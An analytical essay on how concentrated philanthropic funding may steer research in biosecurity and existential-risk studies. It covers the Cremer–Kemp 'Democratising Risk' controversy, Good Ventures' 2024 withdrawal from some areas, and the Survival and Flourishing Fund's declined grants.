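Grant records alone cannot show that funders changed what researchers studied. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) compared the funding of research on CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It analysed the terms in the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers that named any of the four largest American government funders or the four largest philanthropies. The main government agencies funded both the basic biology and the technology. The philanthropies, apart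 from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, mostly concentrated on the technology.

Those philanthropies might have drawn biologists into engineering, or they might have supported people who were already engineers. To tell which happened, someone would have to follow individual researchers, starting before they were funded. They would also have to read more than the abstracts, because an applicant can describe the same work in a new funder's vocabulary.

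Even if the philanthropies did redirect people, they supported only a small share of CRISPR research. The three that concentrated on the technology supported at most 370 of the papers, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, supported 6,218. In AI safety, philanthropies support more of the research than government does, so a philanthropy's preferences are much more likely to shape the whole field.

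### The biosecurity dispute

Soon after Open Philanthropy became a major funder of biosecurity research, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that it was redirecting the field. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks, but Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in biological catastrophes on a global scale. Lentzos wrote that these were among the least likely threats, yet the new funding was taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity. She warned that this could "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking".

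She also objected that Open Philanthropy's large grants gave unusual influence to a few groups it had chosen. She added that it was becoming a force in international policy although, unlike a government, it did not answer to voters, and that it had gained this position faster than academics could examine the effects.

The dispute is partly about the risks themselves. Lentzos has argued elsewhere that synthetic biology is harder than people assume and that terrorists have neither the ability nor much wish to build biological weapons of mass destruction. Someone who agrees with her will naturally see the new grants as a distraction. But an unlikely catastrophe can still have a higher expected death toll than an ordinary outbreak. Suppose an outbreak that kills 100,000 people has a one in ten chance of happening each year, and a catastrophe that kills a billion has a one in a thousand chance.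 Expected deaths are then 10,000 a year from the outbreak and one million a year from the catastrophe. A critic would have to argue that the catastrophe is far less likely than that, or that research can do little about it, to show that it deserves less attention.

Several people replied to Lentzos in an online discussion. One, who disclosed that they advised philanthropists for a living, thought she was treating the field's funding as a fixed sum. The adviser argued that Open Philanthropy's money was additional, so it would be better to ask it to support other biosecurity work as well. The adviser also pointed out that all funders steer research. Governments answer to voters, but they tend to think only a few years ahead, and people in other countries and future generations have no vote. Finally, the adviser suggested that if the researchers were as capable as Lentzos said, Open Philanthropy's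 arguments might have persuaded them to change topic.

Every funder steers research, so critics cannot treat the field before Open Philanthropy arrived as a neutral baseline. But the amount of steering still matters, and it grows with a funder's share of the money.

The argument about additional money is weaker because Lentzos was worried about people as well as money. A new funder can double a field's budget in a year, but not its number of researchers with ten years' experience. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ten of whom study extreme pandemics, and a new funder's money raises that ten to 55. If all 45 extra researchers are new to the field, 90 researchers still study everything else. If 15 of the 45 came from other biosecurity topics, only 75 do. Extreme pandemics would account for 38 per cent of researchers in the first case and 42 per cent in the second. The share of researchers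 working on a favoured topic is therefore a poor guide to whether other topics have lost people, so critics need to count the researchers who remain on those other topics.

Nobody in the discussion had such a count. The best evidence came from a participant who had spoken to biosecurity researchers. The participant said they were excited about the new funder, Open Philanthropy, but wary of how suddenly it had changed what was easy to fund. It had reportedly brought in new people and led some established researchers to change focus. The researchers thought extreme pandemics were a valid concern but should not overwhelm the rest of the field. This is second-hand testimony from an unknown number of people, but it suggests that both sides were partly right.

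The question has become more pressing since then. Coefficient's biosecurity grants have grown at least fivefold since 2024, and the supply of experienced researchers is very unlikely to have kept up. Coefficient also supports training for new specialists, which should help in time, but in the short run some of the new money will probably go to people who would otherwise study something else.

### What researchers leave unsaid

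Fear of losing funding can affect what researchers write even if no funder has ever punished anyone. Suppose a researcher considering a paper that criticises a funder's priorities sees a 10 per cent chance of losing a $200,000 grant over it. The expected loss is $20,000, which may be more than the paper seems worth. If ten funders each provided $20,000 instead, the same chance of losing one funder's support would mean an expected loss of only $2,000. The fear might be groundless in both cases, but it is more likely to stop the researcher from writing the paper when funding is concentrated.

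A funder may not notice that this is happening. It could truthfully say that it has never turned down a critic, because no critics applied. In the cardiology case, other researchers could have concluded from Winkle's cancelled contracts that looking for side effects was unwise, but the historical record doesn't show how many did. Holman and Bruner deliberately left such reactions out of their model, so a real field where people also worry about funders could become more biased than the simulated one.

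The evidence from existential-risk research is mostly testimony. Cremer and Kemp have described researchers' fear of losing funding. In the biosecurity discussion, the participant who had spoken to researchers declined to describe those conversations in detail, because they thought people should feel able to share opinions without having them broadcast. The participant also guessed that Lentzos might have wanted to show that people could criticise Open Philanthropy without suffering for it. That guess suggests that some researchers do not feel safe criticising the funder, but the participant may have kept the conversations private out of ordinary courtesy.

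The Dutch findings are indirectly relevant. Researchers who narrowly missed a grant often did not apply for the next one, so people do act on what they expect from a funder. But these researchers seem to have doubted their chances or lacked the resources to try again, and nothing suggests they were hiding their opinions.

Another participant in the biosecurity discussion proposed asking leading researchers how the money had changed their field. An anonymous survey of this kind could also measure how much researchers adjust their work to the reactions they expect from funders, if it asked which projects they had dropped and why. If researchers with permanent posts or independent incomes published much more criticism than equally sceptical colleagues who lived on grants, fear of losing funding would be a likely explanation.

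### When funders follow one another

Having several funders protects against one funder's mistakes only if they judge proposals independently. If five funders each have a 20 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If four of them copy the first, the chance is only 20 per cent.

Independent judgements also slow selection. In the example with approaches A and B, suppose a second funder supports 25 per cent of researchers in each group without looking at the first funder's choices. Then 47.5 per cent of those using A and 40 per cent of those using B get money from at least one funder. After five rounds, A has 70 per cent of the field instead of 88 per cent. If the second funder copied the first funder's choices, A would still have 88 per cent.

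Having several funders is especially valuable when reviewers disagree, as they often do. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an experiment in which 43 scientists reviewed 25 real NIH applications in mock panels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among individual reviewers began at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

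The NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which made agreement harder to find. Reviewers who can easily tell good proposals from bad ones may still struggle to rank the good ones. If *V* is how much the true quality of proposals varies, *E* is how much reviewers' scores vary through error, and *n* reviewers score each proposal, then:

reliability of the average score = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)

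With *V* = 1, *E* = 2 and three reviewers, reliability is 0.60. If only the best proposals remain and *V* falls to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.13, even though the reviewers are just as careful. In real data from the NIH and a biological research body, which covered both good and bad applications, the reliability of average scores was above 0.6.

Other evidence on whether reviewers agree is mixed. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but agreed on the top ones only 33 to 35 per cent of the time. Greater expertise did not increase agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreement was low. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*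 reports high agreement in a large European programme, even before reviewers met to discuss their scores.

The causes of disagreement among reviewers are still unclear. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested the effects of factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several factors were related to disagreement, but most of the effects were small. The study's *Registered report protocol* notes that disagreement can be useful because reviewers with different backgrounds notice different things. It also cites a literature review that found peer review to be at best a weak predictor of later research performance.

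These studies may not fully apply to existential-risk funding. Its grantmakers often know the applicants, so they may judge some proposals better than a panel would, though they often have less time and less published work to go on. Bad luck with one set of reviewers also matters more when applicants have few others to turn to.

Funders in this field have opportunities to influence one another. The former Coefficient grantmaker describes discussing current work with grantmakers elsewhere so that they can advise each other on decisions, and writing memos to shape how the wider field thinks about strategy. Sharing information this way can prevent duplication and warn others about a badly run project, but it can also spread one person's first impression to everyone else. The panel experiment suggests that grantmakers who reach agreement by talking to each other should not count it as several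 independent opinions.

No study has measured deference among these funders. Overlapping grants don't prove deference, because two funders that back the same institute may have reached the same conclusion separately. A better test would have several funders score the same proposals before they talk, then again after learning what Coefficient thinks. If their scores moved towards Coefficient's view without any new facts about the project, that would be deference.

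### Steering people towards neglected problems

All four mechanisms can also have benign explanations. Researchers follow career incentives even without philanthropic funding, and this can leave important subjects with almost no researchers. A funder that notices such a gap will try to fill it by selecting people who want to work on the problem and persuading others to switch. To an outsider, this looks the same as a funder imposing its own interests. Researchers who stop proposing projects outside a funder's remit may be saving everyone time, and a small funder that follows a larger one may be sensibly relying on better information.

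This defence is more convincing when a funder chooses a problem than when it favours an answer. Drug companies could properly pay for research on heart attacks, but they did harm by favouring methods that made their drugs look good. Similarly, a longtermist donor can reasonably pay people to study extinction from AI. It is harder to defend funding mainly researchers who already think the risk is high, because the field's estimates would then rise without new evidence. A funder could guard against this by also supporting capable people who expect the risk to be small.

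A subject may also stop being neglected, partly because of a funder's grants. It might have five researchers when the funder arrives and 500 a decade later. By then, neglect may be a reason to fund some other problem instead, but the people the funder trained will know the old subject best, will probably write the strongest proposals on it and may sit on the panels that judge them.

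## The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known account of researchers fearing for their funding comes from two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, who both called themselves longtermists. In December 2021 they published a long critique of their field's foundations. In a forum post, Cremer described how colleagues had tried to stop it. *The good delusion*, a 2022 magazine article about effective altruism, opens with a 2017 German profile that presented Cremer, then 22, as a convert to the movement.

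The quality of the paper is a separate question from how its authors were treated, since weak and strong papers alike can meet improper pressure or honest disagreement.

### What the paper argues

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a single outlook has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs:

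- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, for example as enhanced people or digital minds with longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, no matter who enjoys it or when they live.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

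Together these beliefs give the future enormous weight. The paper cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ simulated minds per century if our descendants turned much of the surrounding universe into computers. Even on the lower figure, reducing extinction risk by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷). Someone who accepts the calculation should prefer that to saving a million people today. Cremer and Kemp object that strong longtermists have no principled way to decide when living people should come first.

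Cremer and Kemp also object to what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom described existential risks partly as failures to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable productivity and control over nature. Such failures would include both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years in which people lived sustainably and equitably without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see these as comparable.

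"Democratising Risk" offers thin evidence of what most people think. It cites a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, only some of whom would be total utilitarians. It also cites a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey measures public opinion, and the paper concedes that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. Its claim that few people hold all three beliefs is therefore an inference, though probably a correct one.

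Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to rely on a single unusual view when experts disagree about ethics, though they don't claim the view must be false. Its assumptions can enter definitions, risk estimates and policy advice unnoticed. They add that the approach seems to appeal to important funders, and give Karnofsky's writings as an example. That doesn't show that funders made it dominant. Bostrom published his founding papers more than a decade before Open Philanthropy took that name.

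As its title suggests, the paper's remedy is to make decisions about risk more democratic. The authors worry that governments could misuse the field's ideas, because if preventing extinction outweighs almost everything else, it can seem to justify extreme measures. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the possibility that some future technology will make civilisation so easy to destroy that only intense surveillance and policing could protect it. They also think the field gives up too quickly on banning dangerous technologies, often preferring "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones.

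"Democratising Risk" calls for researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. It also recommends borrowing methods from established kinds of risk assessment, bringing a wider range of people and approaches into the field, and putting the field's policy proposals through democratic deliberation. One example it gives is a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of the public hears from experts and then debates.

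Cremer and Kemp published a version of *Democratising Risk* in 2024 as a chapter of an open-access book. The opening sections are almost word for word the same as in the 2021 version, but a list of highlights replaces the abstract and is more critical. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp wrote that existing approaches "perhaps" risked increasing harm. In the highlights, they say that the field currently poses a high level of "response risk", the danger that its recommendations will do more harm than good. They also say that the dominant approach is aligned with the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

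### What happened and what people feared

In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) says the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom were chosen because the authors expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers engaged carefully and improved it. Others accused the authors of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some, often senior scholars, told the authors privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

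The post mixes events with predictions, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders | Cremer's testimony | Private information from her persuaded a sceptical commenter |
| The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors | Cremer's testimony | Her account alone |
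| Others agreed with the paper but did not dare say so | Cremer's report of private messages | Anonymous commenters said they kept quiet for similar reasons |
| Funders would turn against the authors or their institutes | A fear that senior scholars expressed | No known case, and several grantmakers denied it |

The sceptical commenter, Lukas, wrote that a warning not to criticise central figures for the sake of funding sounded like something only a cartoon villain would say. Another commenter, Joey, replied that he had heard such warnings several times from different people. Lukas then had a call with Cremer and reported that people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication over funding concerns. He added that the case depended on specific circumstances and that not every part of the movement faced the same pressure.

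This is better support than most such stories have, but outsiders still can't check it. Cremer did not name the scholars, to protect their privacy, and "tried to prevent" could mean a threat or strongly worded advice. Her former adviser at the Oxford institute, Ben, vouched for her sincerity but had no first-hand knowledge of the discussions with reviewers.

Cremer wrote in the post that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. In a later comment she said they had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. But she was troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants believed the danger was real and acted on that belief. She argued that even if Open Philanthropy behaved well, people lower down the chain could suppress criticism on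 its behalf.

A different explanation for the hostility emerged later. Émile Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on a very early draft. A commenter called it deceptive to leave this out and asked whether it had affected the paper's reception. Cremer replied that the collaboration had ended because she and Torres wanted different things, and that she had also worried that Torres's name would stop effective altruists from judging the arguments fairly. She said the reviewers she described hadn't known about the early draft. If so, Torres's involvement can't explain their reaction, though some may have noticed the resemblance to Torres's published work, which the paper cites.

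### How the funders responded

Several grantmakers replied in the discussion. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and invited anyone seeking funding for in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism to write to him. Another grantmaker said that publishing such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes in any decision he made. A third wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organisation was also interested in funding critiques.

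These statements are welcome, and the grantmakers would risk their reputations if they later retaliated. But the statements are weaker evidence about what would have happened if the paper had never become public. A grantmaker can also sincerely promise to be fair and still think less of an applicant whose argument they dislike. The promises did not bind the senior scholars who had advised against publication, some of whom had influence over the jobs of people like Cremer.

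No funder is known to have punished either author. At the time, both had full-time research jobs at institutes that the field's donors supported. According to a footnote in the paper, Open Philanthropy had granted more than $14 million to Cremer's institute. One commenter, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who was about to join Open Philanthropy, found no grants to Kemp's institute in Open Philanthropy's database. Open Philanthropy therefore apparently had no funding there to withdraw, though it could still have refused future applications. Kemp's institute did have money from Tallinn.

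Later events don't settle the matter. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, but its trouble with the university began before the paper came out. There could be many reasons why the Cambridge institute is absent from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest main rounds, including that it didn't apply. Totals for whole institutes also don't show what happened to Cremer's and Kemp's own funding.

Cremer described the aftermath more positively than the writing of the paper. She later wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her since publication, and that she hoped to show others that voicing criticism was "not so bad".

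### Was the trouble the paper's quality?

In one of the most popular replies, a commenter called Rubi wrote that the paper was poorly argued and that this was the main reason for the hostility. Rubi said it tried to cover too much, never answered the case for differential technological development, and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in democratic decisions.

Cremer replied that the paper was closer to a research agenda than a refutation. She said it pointed out that one important policy idea lacked peer-reviewed support, and that nobody expected the field's best-known works to answer every conceivable objection. She also said that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a reviewer from the Cambridge institute, had advised the authors to concentrate on one section and to compare the approach with its alternatives, and that one paper could not do both. Rubi answered that they needed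 to address only the most obvious objections. That seems a fair request, because a reader who does not know the other side's case can't tell whether a question is unanswered.

Other commenters found specific errors. "Democratising Risk" says democracies make war less likely, and cites research on democratic peace. One reader pointed out that this research finds that democracies rarely fight each other. Whether they are less warlike in general is disputed, and the reader cited a textbook review in which most studies showed little or no connection. The same reader noted that the paper credits an international treaty with stopping research into weather control, although its own source also describes serious technical obstacles.

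John Halstead and others thought the paper misrepresented Bostrom, who presents the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discusses the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer responded that what matters is who Bostrom's readers are and how they perceive his work, not whether he was speculating or wanted such surveillance. She noted that he had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box on policy implications, and had promoted it in public talks. Her point is a good reason to criticise how he presented the idea, but it doesn't justify leaving out his caveats.

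A grant reviewer who admired parts of the paper raised a more basic problem. He thought people with quite ordinary values would often make the same practical choices as techno-utopians. He imagined someone who wants 8 billion unmodified humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1 per cent of the weight of those alive now. If people live for 80 years, about 10 trillion would be born in that time. At 1 per cent each, they would count for as much as 100 billion present people, over 12 times the current population, so preventing extinction would remain a very high priority. If he is right, Cremer and Kemp's objection matters less for whether to work on preventing extinction than for how to treat technological stagnation, or which sacrifices to accept for safety.

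Several of the objections were specific and substantial, so it is implausible that all the criticism was a cover for protecting funding. But these readers were responding to a published paper, and none of their objections is a reason to block its publication. Several people who disagreed with the paper said they were glad it was out.

Rubi also argued that a researcher who consistently makes bad arguments should eventually lose funding, and that funders should limit the spread of harmful mistakes. Others replied that people should answer bad ideas with counterarguments, and that funders struggle to separate poor work from work they disagree with. Rubi said the point was general and that this paper gave no grounds for cutting anyone's funding. Cremer still took it as an insinuation about her own funding. In a field with few funders, researchers may take even an abstract remark about losing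 funding as a warning.

One participant suggested that having more funders who did not defer to each other would help, because repeated rejection would then be better evidence of a proposal's quality. For example, suppose funders reject 80 per cent of good proposals and 95 per cent of weak ones, and half of all proposals are weak. After one rejection, the chance that a proposal is weak rises from 50 to 54 per cent. After five independent rejections, it is 70 per cent. If the other four funders simply copied the first, it would still be 54 per cent. The participant also warned that funders who disagree too much may fund work that the others consider harmful.

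### After the FTX collapse

The dispute revived on 17 January 2023, two months after FTX failed, when about ten effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*. They said they had reached most of their criticisms separately before discovering in conversation that others shared them. They thought many more people agreed but kept quiet because speaking out could harm their careers and chances of funding.

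On 30 January Vox published an essay by Cremer (2023), *How effective altruists ignored risk*. It opens with her remark on a podcast in May 2022 that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She did not yet know about the bets Bankman-Fried was making with other people's money. The essay calls for a humbler, less centralised movement. After Griffes (2023) linked to it on the forum, a reader, JWS, praised most of it, apart from "a few potshots", and noted that Cremer did not mainly blame longtermism or utilitarianism for Bankman-Fried's conduct.

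Both publications moved the argument from one paper to the structure of the movement. FTX gave critics a clear example of donors and leaders failing to examine a powerful funder, but it is weaker evidence that critics lose grants. Even people with no fear of retaliation may have failed to question Bankman-Fried because they trusted him or knew little about his business.

The anonymous authors got a polite reception but still withheld their names. In *Preamble to the Preamble*, published a week or so later, they reported receiving emails from very prominent members of the movement and praised those members' willingness to discuss concrete action. ConcernedEAs, the group's shared account, called it admirable that leading funders had encouraged applicants to express their real views. But before its members would use their names, the group wanted "costly signals", actions that would be hard for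 funders to take if they did not mean what they said. Funders could pay for criticism, for instance through prizes, but that would not necessarily reassure someone criticising the funders' own power.

Anonymity protects the authors and makes their main claim hard to test. Outsiders can't find out whether they depended on the funders they feared or were later refused money. If they had signed the document and kept their funding, that would have been evidence against their fears, but signing would have meant risking that funding.

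### Why so few cases are known

Defenders of effective altruism often reply that it is unusually open to criticism. One reader of Cremer's post had seen much worse behaviour in other academic and professional settings. The commenter who was about to join Open Philanthropy had spent a lot of time looking for a clear case of retaliation and found mostly vague accusations. Torres had collected reports of censorship from across the movement, but this commenter said the resulting article's section on people being "cancelled" described only one actual incident, the deletion of a Facebook post in 2013. The commenter expected at least one clear example to have surfaced if the problem were as bad as critics claimed.

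Another reader asked ConcernedEAs, who wrote *Doing EA Better*, to name a high-quality critique that had not received proper consideration. Under their follow-up, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, commenters debated an earlier article on conflicts of interest and cryptocurrency. One thought the article would have had more effect if it had said more plainly that cryptocurrency was bad, though another thought it had said so plainly. Effective altruists may have paid the article too little attention, but there is no sign in the exchange that anyone punished its author.

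Another detailed complaint in the discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper came from Michael Plant, who studies happiness. He said he had urged GiveWell about once a year since 2015 to take mental health and measures of happiness more seriously, and had come to feel that its staff hoped he would go away. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he had examined the subject in 2015, found serious weaknesses in the evidence and moved on, but had published only some notes of conversations. In this case, at least, a funder had considered an idea and rejected it. The case concerns a different cause and involves no punishment, but it shows how easily outsiders can suspect neglect when a funder doesn't publish its reasons.

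The absence of examples is some evidence against widespread retaliation by funders, since a researcher who lost a grant after publishing a critique could report it, perhaps with emails as proof. It is much weaker evidence against self-censorship. As one commenter told a reader who was reassured by the paper's publication, nobody hears about papers that pressure keeps from appearing. One known case would suggest about one case in total if nine in ten discouraged authors published anyway and spoke about it, but about ten if only one in ten did, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

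Cremer and Kemp were also in an unusually good position to criticise effective altruism, because each had a full-time research job. Another commenter thought that doing so properly took so much time that people without such jobs could hardly manage it. Senior researchers who advise juniors against publishing know most about how often fear of funders stops a paper, but none of those Cremer described explained their reasons in the discussion.

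## Grants ended or withdrawn for reasons other than research quality

Nobody has shown that a funder punished Cremer or Kemp. But funders in this field have stopped paying for work that they or their advisers still thought valuable, and some have said so publicly. Good Ventures made the largest such decision in 2024.

### The areas Good Ventures left

Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not start funding new ones in the near term. Those it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, or less than $37.5 million a year if its giving was close to the $750 million a year that Open Philanthropy then reported. That upper limit is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round, though the true figure may be much lower.

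The announcement did not list the affected areas. Berger, explaining the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the single example of research on whether digital minds, such as AI systems with experiences of their own, could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new area, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter it rather than leaving it. Forum readers, relying on what they had heard, added work on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and on some uses of gene editing. The total budget for farm animals stayed the same.

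Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, confirmed that the donors had made the decision and had not relied on the organisation, which advises them, to weigh its costs and benefits. Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial, but not necessarily that the change was huge, as Habryka had described it.

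### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures said its leaders wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in more and had the time and energy to engage with. A reader suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors saw little value in the other areas. Moskovitz replied that he generally thought all the areas were valuable in expectation, but that each one placed a burden on him beyond the money.

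He was willing to accept such consequences where he felt sure of the cause. For example, he continued his political giving even though it made him anxious about retribution. He felt less sure about insects, which competed for his attention with chickens, cows and pigs. He had thought about them for a long time without being convinced, and wanted someone who felt strongly about them to take over.

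His reasons were partly about reputation. He feared that work on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, even though AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. But he objected when readers treated public relations as his only reason. He said that energy, attention and political influence were also limited, more so than his capital.

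Several people suggested that Moskovitz give money to an independent body and let it take responsibility for unusual grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still blame him. In 2019 he and his wife had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, although the grant was for unrelated work. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, yet many people in the city held him responsible for Boudin's rise, and a public correction helped only a little.

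He had also lost trust in some of the people he funded. He had disagreed too often with the results of grants to the rationalist community, a network centred on the website LessWrong, and he did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He disliked the community's readiness to discuss ideas regardless of their associations, which he thought let in people with fringe views. He had first tried to judge grants one at a time, but his early impressions predicted the results poorly, so he adopted broader exclusions.

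The exclusions therefore had two kinds of reasons. Leaving out digital minds or insects is a choice of subject, which any funder has to make. Avoiding a community because of the people it tolerates can exclude a good researcher working on a subject that the donor still funds. The second kind fits the definition of gatekeeping more closely, although Moskovitz controlled only his own money and said openly that he hoped others would fund the work.

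### The objections

Habryka made the most sustained case against the exits. He had a direct interest, since Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs, which operates LessWrong. He said he wanted funders to judge his work by its effect on AI risk, not to let him spend the money however he liked. He thought Good Ventures was blacklisting a community and calling it prioritisation. Moskovitz accepted that he had acted without making fine distinctions, but not that he had hidden this.

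Habryka also thought the strategy would backfire. He believed that willingness to study strange questions had attracted some of the field's most capable people and several of its other donors, including Tallinn, McCaleb and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. He thought dropping those questions could drive such people away. He named institutes and research topics that he believed had attracted these donors, but gave no evidence of what had persuaded each one.

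Another reader pointed out that most of the recent bad press concerned AI extinction risk and billionaire philanthropy, which Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz expected the criticism to continue but thought a smaller range of grants would attract less of it. One participant warned that new funders might care less than Moskovitz did about the movement's reputation, so more varied funding could bring more of the embarrassments he wanted to avoid. Moskovitz replied that more funders would at least share the work of choosing and defending grants.

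Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for the shortage of alternatives. He said its staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had designed for several donors to use. A reader objected that Tallinn was already paying for such work and was the natural person to do so. Habryka replied that he had asked Open Philanthropy only for development and running costs, to build something that would attract more donors. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He had thought the field was at last gaining more large funders when FTX appeared.

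Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund anyone even close to the right of centre. A senior figure in the movement replied that this was false. Others found counterexamples, including three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, and a 2021 grant for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union. These grants disprove the claim about Open Philanthropy's whole history, but they are weaker evidence about its practice after the 2024 exits. A participant who used an AI model to search the 2024 grants found none to right-leaning American political groups, but pointed out that too little time had passed for the absence to mean much.

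### Who replaced the money

Much of Rethink Priorities' recent work, including its research on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects, had depended on funding from Good Ventures. The Navigation Fund, another philanthropy, promised to keep the insect programme funded through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding. The group also thought it had lost substantial funding for research on digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative. It had raised some money for that research elsewhere but had no long-term commitments.

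Other funders work on digital minds too. Manifund reports that Longview has a private fund for the subject and that Macroscopic includes the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. Neither source shows how much of the lost money these funders replaced.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on humanity's broad long-term prospects, case by case. The announcement is better evidence that Good Ventures had been restricting conservative AI policy grants than anything in the earlier argument, since it could not otherwise have widened the range. Moskovitz made his grant to the Foundation for American Innovation in 2026, and he also began funding Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

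The announcement did not mention insects or wild animals. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it was working with more donors by then and could often find another funder for a promising project. But a new research group might not survive a year without its main funder, and the later change of mind would not help people who had already left the field.

### Recommended grants that the organisers declined

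In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the fund's rounds, declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged this in an update on 9 September, according to Manifund, and said the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

A shortage of money is probably not the reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had told applicants to expect a total of $20 million to $40 million from Tallinn across all its 2026 rounds. After Moskovitz joined, the fund recommended $63.13 million in the main round alone.

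SFC says it can refuse grants because it is responsible for the effects of those it helps to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC is most likely to object when it thinks a grant's risks outweigh its benefits. If there is serious dispute about whether they do, SFC consults the panel of outside organisations, which reviewed roughly one in six of the round's proposals.

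This weakens the main protection that the S-process gives to unpopular work, since one evaluator's enthusiasm is no longer enough if SFC objects. Such a check is defensible, because an evaluator who underestimates a danger can otherwise impose it on everyone else. The fund has not published how many recommended grants it declined or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether SFC used the power sparingly. They also cannot tell whether the declined applicants found money elsewhere.

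The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its evaluators also disagreed about the panel's authority. The fund has since corrected its early messages about a veto, blaming internal confusion for which Ashkie takes responsibility. The correction settles the panel's formal role, but it may not satisfy an evaluator who objected to any veto, since SFC can still stop a grant after hearing how many members opposed it.

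SFC chose the panel from organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. These groups know the field's dangers well, but they may compete with the applicants they assess. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the four named members, was due to receive money from the same round. There is no evidence that any member opposed a rival, and only SFC's staff and the funders see members' individual opinions. Members can speak freely because their opinions are confidential, but an applicant cannot answer a hostile one.

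The evidence from evaluators is less complete. *SFF is very suboptimal* says the fund introduced confusing eligibility rules, partly to avoid supporting a large share of "advocacy" projects. It argues that the rules wasted evaluators' time and put good grants at risk. In their reply, the organisers corrected points about workload and software but did not address the eligibility rules. A second evaluator said they had agreed, at the fund's suggestion, to wait to write about their greatest concern until the fund had a final policy in September. Applications had closed on 22 April, so if that policy affected eligibility, applicants could not have known its final terms when they applied.

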